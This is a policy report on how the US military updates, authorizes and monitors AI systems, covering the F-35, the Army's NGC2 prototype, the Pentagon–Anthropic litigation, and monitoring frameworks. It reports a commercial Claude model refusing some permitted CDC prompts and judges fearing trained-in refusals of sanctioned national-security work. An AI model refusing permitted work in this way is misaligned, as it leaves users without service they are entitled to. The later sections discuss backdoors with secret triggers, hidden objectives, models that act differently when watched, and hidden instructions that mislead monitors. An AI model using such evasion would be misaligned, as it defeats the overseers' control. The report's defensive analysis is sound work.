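Testing could not keep pace either. A cloud team can copy its live system in minutes, but testing an F-35 release requires laboratories, aircraft with the right hardware, trained pilots and time on a range. Ranges cannot reproduce a dense modern air defense, so the program needed an advanced simulator for its hardest trials, which it completed in September 2023, years later than planned. Older and newer aircraft have different computers, so testers must check some changes more than once.

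The program later moved from six-month to roughly yearly releases of new capabilities. It then had problems with Technology Refresh 3, the new computers and other hardware that much of Block 4 needs. The Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s with this hardware in July 2023 and resumed a year later, with interim software that was good enough for training but not for combat. In its fiscal 2024 report, the test office still saw no improvement in the program's ability to deliver and test software on schedule. GAO reported in September 2025 that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

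This record does not show whether yearly releases are better or worse than six-month ones. The program changed the interval at about the same time as it struggled with new hardware, and nobody ran the two schedules side by side. The number of open deficiencies is also an imperfect measure, because more testing finds more faults. A fighter jet is a difficult case for frequent updates, because a software fault can endanger the pilot and many faults appear only in flight.

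But the F-35 does show the risk of setting a release interval before a program can test each release. In the patch-timing calculations, frequent releases are better if smaller releases carry less risk. The F-35's releases were scheduled to be frequent, but they still contained changes that affected one another, and testers could not examine them quickly enough. A program office that promises a new AI model every 30 days could repeat this mistake if it cannot check each version's answers in that time.

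In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the department's independent test office, DOT&E, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, to save money and speed up weapons programs. The services still run most tests themselves, but a smaller office can closely oversee fewer of them at a time when the department wants software to change more often.

### The Army's command system and the September 2025 memo

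Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's attempt to replace many separate command systems with one that combines a unit's data. In July 2025, the Army gave a team led by the defense company Anduril a contract worth about $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Palantir and Microsoft were among its partners. The Army wanted soldiers to use early versions in exercises and developers to change the software as they learned.

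On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, then the Army's chief technology officer and the authorizing official for the prototype, rated it "very high risk" in a memo. Chiulli is the official who described Project Gatekeeper a year later. According to the memo, any authorized user could reach all applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or need to know. The system did not record what users did, so an intruder could have gone unnoticed.

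The prototype also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. A scan of one found 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting review. These counts somewhat exaggerate the danger, because scanners report many flaws that an attacker cannot reach. The lack of access limits and logs was more serious, because it would have made any successful attack more damaging and harder to investigate.

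When Breaking Defense and Reuters reported on the memo in early October, Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and ranking security problems, and Army officials said the team had already dealt with the main ones.

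These replies and the memo can both be right. Chiulli assessed the software as it stood in early September, and an advantage of continuous development is that a team can add logging and tighter permissions in a few weeks. However, new logs could not show whether anyone had misused the prototype before logging began.

Most of the public evidence for the repairs comes from statements by the Army and the companies, all of which wanted the project to continue. Repeating the assessment with the same tests would provide stronger evidence and show whether later releases had kept the new access limits, since an update can remove a protection.

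The memo shows how an authorizing official outside the development team can help. The developers had a working product and a demanding customer, and the official pointed out that basic controls were missing. The memo also shows a problem with the 2026 software instruction's exemption for early prototypes. A prototype that a real division uses in exercises may be early in its development but already hold information an adversary would want to steal.

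### The dispute over Claude

Access and logs determine who can use a system, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also raised the question of who can change it. The dispute was about contract terms, as the removal of Claude from the plans for GenAI.mil showed. The lawsuits still produced unusually detailed evidence about a vendor's control over a model on a military network.

Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. On March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the case against the company in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Government lawyers repeated the claim in court later that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic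 lawsuit*.

Michael also feared hidden biases, backdoors and "drift," by which he meant that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Training Claude on new data would produce a different model, so the department would face an ordinary model update rather than drift in the usual sense.

Anthropic's sworn account was very different. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's role ends when it provides a model to the department or a defense contractor. The deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. Claude Gov's monitor assigns risk scores to prompts, but it cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

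In this account, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to update a Claude model, which it cannot patch like ordinary software. The cloud provider and the department run security tests and their own evaluations before they approve the new model for operational use. Evaluators give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with that of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

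Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were also only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. This weakens the claim that Anthropic could watch an operation and switch the model off when it disapproved.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into deployed models. The government had retreated from its backdoor argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It now argued mainly that it could not trust the company. Lin also noted that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own tests would fail to catch drift or hidden bias.

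Lin decided the case from documents and sworn statements, and nobody inspected the software for the court. The undisputed account also came from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. But the government had good reason to contradict it and controlled the networks where Claude ran, so its failure to produce contrary evidence is fairly strong support for the account.

### The next version

Lin's ruling covered a designation under one law. The Pentagon had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Congress assigned cases under that act to the appeals court in Washington. On September 25, that court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

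The first law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The second covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the majority held that this requires no hostile intent. The judges could therefore accept that Anthropic had no access to deployed models and still find a risk in how it trains new ones.

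At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the AI everyone would need in three months would be "totally different" from the current one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he wrote in the ruling that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber." Freezing a model protects it from its vendor's later changes but also stops it from improving.

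The majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it trains restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse national security work the department considered permitted under its contract.

A milder problem of this kind had already occurred at a civilian agency. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and Lin found no sign that anyone had added the limits maliciously. A tool can be less useful to an agency simply because its developers had a different customer in mind, even if the vendor is not hostile.

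Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law to cover deceptive or subversive acts but not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. The distinction also matters for testing. Evaluators can write prompts that show exactly where a disclosed restriction applies, whereas they may not know to test for a secret one. Disclosure also lets the department decide whether to accept the restriction.

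The two courts also disagreed about the alternatives to excluding Claude. Lin found no record of what less drastic measures the department had considered. The majority in Washington held that Hegseth could exclude Claude outright instead of undertaking a slow and uncertain examination of every use by every major contractor. Excluding Claude did not remove the technical problem, because any model that replaced it also came from a company that trains restrictions into its products, and evaluators would still have to look for unwanted refusals. The government could reply that a vendor that had agreed to all lawful uses had less reason to add such restrictions.

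Both cases may continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, based on three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

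For now, Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the second lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. FedScoop's *Record 'has gotten worse for the government' in Anthropic dispute, judge says* reported that a government lawyer told Lin in July the department would finish removing Claude by September 30.

### What an approval step can reveal

Both cases suggest that the department controls the model it already has, but the vendor decides what goes into the next one.

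| Action | Can Anthropic do it alone? | What the department can do |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a deployed model | No, on the undisputed evidence | Keep using its existing copy |
| Change a deployed model's weights | No, on the same evidence | Keep the old weights until it approves a replacement |
| Train a new restriction into the next model | Yes | Test the new model and reject it |
| Stop offering new models | Yes, unless a contract prevents it | Keep the old model for a while or change vendors |

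An approval step protects users from an AI tool being replaced suddenly and without notice. On a military network that requires approval for every change, testers would have a chance to catch an update like the one that set off Grok's extremist posts.

This protection covers only the changes that need approval. Anthropic's account concerns its own access to the model. A contractor that hosts Claude might still be able to rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a filter or connect it to new data without changing the approved weights. The account also covers only one company's arrangements, so a programme that uses another vendor's model has to check who controls that model.

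Officials who approve a new model learn much less about what it contains, because they have to rely on documents and test results. Suppose a new version refuses a type of request that makes up one in 100,000 real prompts. If evaluators replay 3,000 randomly chosen past prompts, there is about a 97 percent chance that none will be of that type. The model could pass every test and still refuse such a request during an operation where it matters.

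Targeted tests work better when evaluators know what to look for. For example, if a vendor discloses that its model will not help select human targets, testers can write 50 requests for that help in a morning and record the answers. The experiments with hidden behavior suggest that such tests would probably miss a backdoor activated by a secret trigger.

A contract could require vendors to describe every restriction they deliberately train into a new version and to leave the previous version in place while the department tests the new one. That would help with the kind of refusal the Washington judges had in mind. But even an honest vendor could not provide a complete list, because models also learn mistaken judgments from their training data that their developers did not intend and may not have noticed.

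## What continuous monitoring would need to cover

Pre-release tests will usually miss a refusal that affects one prompt in 100,000, but on a platform that handles 5 million prompts a day, users would encounter it about 50 times daily. Monitoring should detect such failures in use and limit the damage while someone decides what to do.

### What the rules require now

DoD requires cybersecurity monitoring for AI systems and lets the details vary with the mission. An authorizing official may accept the risk of leaving a system unmonitored, but must justify that decision in the plan of action and in a formal exception to policy.

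According to the department's AI guide, monitoring should detect when a model departs from the behavior it learned in training. It should also detect floods of junk data ("chaff") meant to influence the system's answers, and hostile queries that drive up the cost of monitoring. The program scans the deployed system with the tool that U.S. Cyber Command prescribes, scans again whenever it adds a model, and reviews its security controls at least once a year.

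These duties are fairly clear for servers but vague for models. DoD acknowledges that the CDAO and system owners will probably still have to decide how often to measure a model's performance and how far it may fall before someone must act. CDAO's *Risk Management*, a self-assessment page for offices that adopt AI, includes a question about whether a monitoring plan exists but sets no thresholds either. The logistics command could presumably pass its annual review without measuring how often the spare-parts assistant is wrong.

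The guide's table of monitoring controls assigns trend analysis to the infrastructure layer but not to the model, even though DoD lists drift among the threats to deployed models. Without trend analysis, a model that gets slightly worse every month may never set off an alarm.

### NIST's work on monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines what organizations monitor once an AI system is in use and what hinders them. The team, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, including Pentagon staff, and reviewed 87 papers.

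The team sorted monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects people on a large scale. The Pentagon's monitoring rules mostly cover the fourth category, attacks. A wrong part number belongs in the first category, while a mechanic who stops checking part numbers because they have been right for months belongs in the third. That third category made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature.

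Rao and colleagues conclude that validated methods are only beginning to appear. Workshop participants wanted to know how often to monitor, who should do it and what to do about an anomaly. The workshops collected opinions rather than measurements, but they show that people who run these systems still had basic questions about monitoring them.

NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. In January, NIST (2026) circulated a draft outline for predictive AI, such as a model that uses sensor data to forecast which machine will fail next. NIST warns in the draft that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behavior. It proposes vulnerability scans at deployment, at intervals based on risk, and after "significant" changes to the model or pipeline, a term that has already caused trouble in the rules on authorization.

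NIST is due to cover chatbots and agents in separate volumes. In late October, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the outline for predictive systems, and NIST planned to finish the series in 2027. The page's title follows a September executive order that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a broader companion document, is also a preliminary draft. A program that runs a chatbot today therefore has to write much of its monitoring plan itself.

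### Eight layers to watch

Suppose the spare-parts assistant can now submit orders. Its monitoring plan could cover the eight layers below. The thresholds are examples, and the command would adjust them once it knew its own normal figures.

| Layer | Signal | Threshold | How often | Who acts | What they stop or restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Strange connections, failed logins, open flaws | Contact with an unknown address, or a critical flaw past its deadline | Every few minutes; full scan daily | Cybersecurity service provider | Isolate the server and rebuild it from a clean copy |
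| Identity and version | Digital fingerprints of the model, instructions and filters | Any difference from the approved list | At each start and every hour | Platform operator | Block the changed part and restore the approved one |
| Behavior on fixed tests | Errors on 500 questions with known answers | 28 errors, if about 20 is normal | After each change and every night | Program's AI team | Return to the previous version |
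| Live inputs and outputs | Hidden instructions, floods of junk, refusals, unreadable orders | A suspected attack, or twice the normal rate for an hour | Continuously | Security analyst or AI team | Pause the session or tighten a filter |
| Retrieved data | New, altered or outdated documents | An unapproved source, or 5% of manuals changed in a day | At each import | Data owner | Quarantine the documents and restore the old collection |
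| Permissions and actions | Tools used, size and destination of orders | Any action outside the agreed limits | Before each action | Order system, then a supply officer | Refuse the order and limit the assistant to drafting |
| Mission results and user reports | Returned parts, delayed repairs, complaints | Returns 20% above normal, or one dangerous error | Reports daily, results monthly | Logistics command | Require human approval of every order |
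| Supplier notices | Reported flaws, model faults, retirement dates | Any notice about a component in use | Daily; urgent notices on arrival | Program office | Patch, add a filter or disconnect |

Infrastructure is the easiest layer to monitor because the tools already exist and cATO holders must monitor both the pipeline and the live system. The Department of Defense criteria also distinguish between whether a security policy is carried out, how well it works and how it affects the mission. For a patch, the program could count how many servers have it, how many test attacks still succeed and how many hours mechanics went without the assistant. Tracking only the first figure could miss a break-in, because attackers might get in even when every server has the patch.

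Tracing a single wrong order may still be difficult because the cloud provider, the platform and the program each keep some of the logs. Rao and colleagues list this fragmented logging as a main obstacle to monitoring operations.

Fingerprints are easy to compute and cause almost no false alarms. For instructions, the program should fingerprint both the stored file and the complete text that the model receives. Checking only the file might have missed the cause of Grok's extremist posts, which lay in the surrounding code. A list of approved fingerprints would not work for the agents that GenAI.mil users build, since their owners can rewrite them at any time. The platform could instead log each change to these agents and limit what they may do.

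An AI tool's behavior can change even when its fingerprint still matches, as Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 showed. So the program should run its fixed tests every night, even if nobody has updated anything.

To set the threshold, the team could first run the approved version on the same 500 questions 20 times. If it makes between 17 and 23 errors each time, 28 errors on a later night would be a good reason to investigate. A slow rise to 25 errors would usually stay below the threshold, but the average of a week's runs would reveal it. The team would also need to keep the test's answer key current. If a manufacturer replaces a part number in June and nobody updates the key, the assistant's correct answer will count as an error.

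Retrieved data needs its own checks because a new document can change an answer overnight without altering any fingerprint on the approved list. One control NIST is considering would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This would stop a manual from an unknown website, but not a rigged manual that a real supplier uploaded after being hacked. Scanning for hidden instructions and limiting bulk changes would catch some of those.

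Mission results are the closest measure of what the command cares about, but they arrive late and it takes many orders to show a trend. Suppose the assistant places 20,000 orders a month and units normally return 400 of them, or 2 percent, because the part was wrong. An increase to 480 would be far too large to be chance. A depot with 200 orders a month would expect four returns, but would see eight or more by chance in about one month in 20. The command should therefore combine results from many depots before looking for a trend, but treat a single dangerous error at any depot as an emergency.

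User reports arrive sooner but are less representative. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy. Adding a "wrong part" button to the form mechanics already use for returns would probably help, since pressing it would take only a second.

The supplier layer works reasonably well for ordinary software with an accurate bill of materials. Rao and colleagues found no settled channel for reporting problems with models. Some participants didn't know where to report bad model behavior, as opposed to a conventional vulnerability, and companies have little incentive to publicize incidents. A program's contract may have to require the supplier to report model faults.

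### How well monitors work

Good evidence on detection rates is scarce. Rao and colleagues give none for any monitoring system, and no public study seems to have measured how well a complete system detects problems on a military network. Engineers can verify fingerprints and order limits like any other code, but the reliability of monitors that judge what a prompt means or whether an answer is right is much less certain.

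In one experiment in the NIST review, researchers gave several teams a model with a hidden objective and told them to find it. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Spotting the same objective in live traffic should be harder, since these teams could audit the model at leisure. Monitoring a model's written reasoning has shown early promise, but a model that behaves differently when it detects monitoring could undermine that approach too.

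Even a monitor that is right nearly every time can overwhelm its operators with false alarms. Suppose the half million people who use GenAI.mil almost every day send ten prompts each, and 50 of those 5 million prompts are hostile. If the monitor catches 90 percent of the hostile prompts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it would produce about 45 true alerts and 5,000 false ones a day, or one real alert in every 112.

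If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 420 hours, or a full shift for more than 50 people. Catching all 50 hostile prompts would hardly change this, because the workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, as two other sets of assumed figures show.

| Monitor | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Hostile prompts missed | Analyst hours a day |
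|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 45 | 5,000 | 5 | 420 |
| Stricter setting: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 30 | 500 | 20 | 44 |
| First monitor plus a second check that keeps 90% of true alerts and 1% of false ones | 40 or 41 | 50 | 9 or 10 | 7.5 |

The second check seems well worth adding, but only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Two models trained on similar data may misjudge the same prompts, and then the second check would remove far fewer false alerts. The figures in the last row are therefore optimistic.

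In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Navy Installations Command official Shery Thomas calls for systems to react to an anomaly on their own and "lower the temperature" until a person steps in. With 5,000 false alerts a day, the automatic reaction has to be mild, such as asking a mechanic to confirm an order, which takes a minute. Locking 5,000 accounts every day would do more harm than most attackers could.

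A model update can also make a monitor less accurate. If the new version writes longer answers or quotes more from the manuals, a monitor tuned on the old version may flag 0.3 percent of harmless traffic instead of 0.1 percent. Analysts would then face 15,000 false alerts a day, even if attackers had done nothing new. The program should replay a sample of harmless prompts and known attacks through the monitor whenever it replaces the model.

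### How long test evidence stays valid

Repeating every test all the time would be expensive and mostly pointless. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, separates four activities with different schedules:

- **Calendar review:** At the end of a fixed period, someone checks whether the evidence and the authorization are still current.
- **Continuous monitoring:** Automated checks compare signals with preset thresholds. They show whether a signal has crossed its threshold, but not whether the safeguards work.
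- **Scheduled challenge:** Staff deliberately cause a failure to see whether the safeguards and monitors respond.
- **Event-triggered reassessment:** After an update, an incident or a new permission, the team works out which evidence still holds.

DoD's yearly control review counts as a calendar review, and a scan after adding a model counts as a small event-triggered reassessment. The AI guide's monitoring section doesn't include a scheduled challenge, although cATO holders need a yearly penetration test. For the spare-parts assistant, a tester could submit an order for 10,000 tires and check whether the order system rejects it, who gets the alert and how long that person takes to respond.

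For reassessment, Srivastava proposes listing the components that each piece of evidence depends on, including prompts, tools, permissions and data sources as well as the model. The effect of a change then depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed component.

| The evidence's reliance on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
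| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Retest" means the evidence can support the existing authorization until a stated deadline but cannot justify giving the system new rights. The results on part numbers depend critically on the model, so a minor model update would call for a retest, and switching vendors would invalidate them. A test showing that the order system rejects orders above a certain value would remain valid after either change if the order system enforces that limit without the model.

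Someone still has to decide whether a change is minor or major, and the framework has no rule for many small patches that add up to a large change. Srivastava leaves organizations to set their own limit. The framework handles missing information better. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs a retest after anything larger than a patch, which gives teams a reason to keep the lists complete.

For the highest-priority risks, Srivastava proposes daily signal checks, weekly human review, monthly safeguard tests and a new authorization at least every 90 days. For the lowest-priority risks, signal checks can be monthly and an authorization can last a year. Both authorization periods are much shorter than the three years an ATO can last. An official with 300 high-priority systems would have to sign about 1,200 renewals a year, so the 90-day limit could work only for a small number of systems.

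The framework also gives default responses. A completed harmful event in a high-consequence area stops the system until someone has reviewed it, as does the failure of a safeguard that was the only barrier to such an event. If reviewers have more alerts than they can handle, the matter goes to a higher authority, because alerts that go unread are not being monitored.

Detecting a failure isn't enough to contain it. The chance of containment is *d × t × c*, where *d* is the chance that a monitor detects the failure, *t* is the chance that staff then act in time, and *c* is the chance that their action contains it. If these are, for example, 90, 50 and 80 percent, the chance of containment is 36 percent. Raising detection to 99 percent increases that only to about 40 percent, while raising timely action to 90 percent increases it to about 65 percent. A program whose staff respond slowly should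 therefore speed up their response before it buys another detector.

Nobody has shown that the framework improves decisions. Srivastava developed it alone and illustrated it with an invented customer-service agent. The paper sets out seven hypotheses for others to test, including one about whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist, and its separation of the four activities is sensible whether or not the detailed schedules prove sound.

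### Checking an agent's authority before it acts

An agent's approval can go out of date within minutes. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to check it again at the last moment:

1. The organization sets the most that the agent may ever do.
2. Software keeps track of the evidence and conditions that justify each right. If they no longer hold, it reduces the agent's rights and gives the new set of rights a new version number.
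3. Each approved action carries the version number under which the agent received approval.
4. A gateway in front of the target system compares that number with the current one and rejects the action if they differ.

Suppose the spare-parts assistant gets approval at 9:00 to order 40 hydraulic pumps, and the order waits in a queue under version 41. At 9:10, a check finds that the stock figures are two days old, so the software limits the assistant to drafting orders, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the gateway at 9:15, the gateway rejects it because version 41 is no longer current. A system that checked only whether the assistant's account had ordering rights at 9:00 would have let the order through.

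In this example, the model did not change and nobody edited a policy. The proposal's main attraction for monitoring is that a warning about old data or a failed test can reduce an agent's rights without waiting for an administrator.

Shajari tested the design with automated scenarios in a simulated trading system, where it rejected outdated actions before they reached a simulated broker. The tests show that the software behaves as designed in one setting, but they don't show that it prevents harm elsewhere. The protection also depends on the target system. If an old supply database accepts the order in one step and carries it out in another, the assistant's rights could change in between. A false alarm could also remove the assistant's ordering rights during an operation, so the command needs a quick way for a person to place the order instead.

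Srivastava would classify actions by how hard they are to reverse, and require human approval above a chosen level of difficulty. Looking up a part number has no outside effect. A reservation can expire, while canceling an order takes a phone call and perhaps a fee. Nobody can take back a part that a unit has installed and flown with. The assistant might make reservations without approval but need it for orders.

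A human approval step deserves trust only if someone has tested it. Under the framework, testers mix known errors into the normal workload and count how many the reviewer catches. They also count how many correct requests the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. If a supply officer approves 300 orders a day, spending a few seconds on each, the test may show that the approval step adds little protection.

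### Obstacles on military networks

One workshop participant asked how to monitor AI in an air-gapped environment, which has no connection to outside networks, but Rao and colleagues record no answer. Some layers should still work, because a ship's own server can compare fingerprints, run the fixed tests and enforce order limits if the program has agreed on thresholds and responses before the ship sails. But the crew would not receive supplier notices or help from outside specialists, and an error that appeared once on each of 30 ships would look like chance to each crew.

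The program could make the assistant's rights expire after, say, two weeks without contact. This would limit the damage from a flaw the crew hasn't heard about, but it could disable the assistant while the ship stays silent to avoid detection. A better compromise might be to keep the lookup and drafting functions and let the captain decide about orders.

Classified logs make failures harder to diagnose because the department holds the prompts and answers that show a failure, while the vendor has the training data and most of the engineers who could explain it. The hidden-objective experiment suggests how much the department loses by not having the training data. Vendors can assign cleared engineers to government sites, but they may have few such engineers. The program can also rewrite a failure as an unclassified example, but that risks removing the detail that caused it.

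Sharing only totals would be safer, such as a report that errors on one type of part number had doubled since the last update. Even totals would need a security review. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. In a supply system, a sudden rise in questions about one aircraft could reveal preparations for an operation.

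Every layer of monitoring is short of staff. AI monitoring would add work for people who already struggle to keep up, and it requires rarer skills. Workshop participants warned that an organization without enough AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. Thomas told GovCIO Media & Research that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of three-year approvals. Retraining might help with that, but it won't meet a need for 50 analysts a day.

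When a program cannot afford every check, Srivastava would fund the most consequential ones first and reserve some capacity for random audits. The program would report any dropped checks to senior managers instead of quietly giving those checks a lower priority. An authorizing official would then at least know which risks were not being monitored.

Attackers can also target the monitors. DoD lists evasion, junk data and deliberately raised costs as threats to monitoring. In the false-alarm example, an attacker with a stolen account could send 20,000 harmless prompts that look suspicious, which would multiply the day's alerts by five and could hide a real attack. Per-account limits and software that groups similar alerts would make this much harder.

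If the monitor is also an AI model, a hidden instruction in a parts manual could mislead both it and the assistant. NIST suggests giving monitoring agents separate identities and only the access they need. The monitor should be able to raise an alert or reduce the assistant's permissions, but never approve an order. Replacing the monitor's model is also a model update, so it needs its own tests.

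A monitor that has stopped working can be hard to distinguish from one that has nothing to report. The program should send a known attack through the system at irregular times and treat a missing alert as a failure. A few successful tests are weak evidence of reliability. In Srivastava's invented example, all ten drills trigger a response in time, yet the true success rate could still be as low as 69 percent. The test attacks must also vary, because an intruder who recognized them could let those alerts through and suppress the rest.
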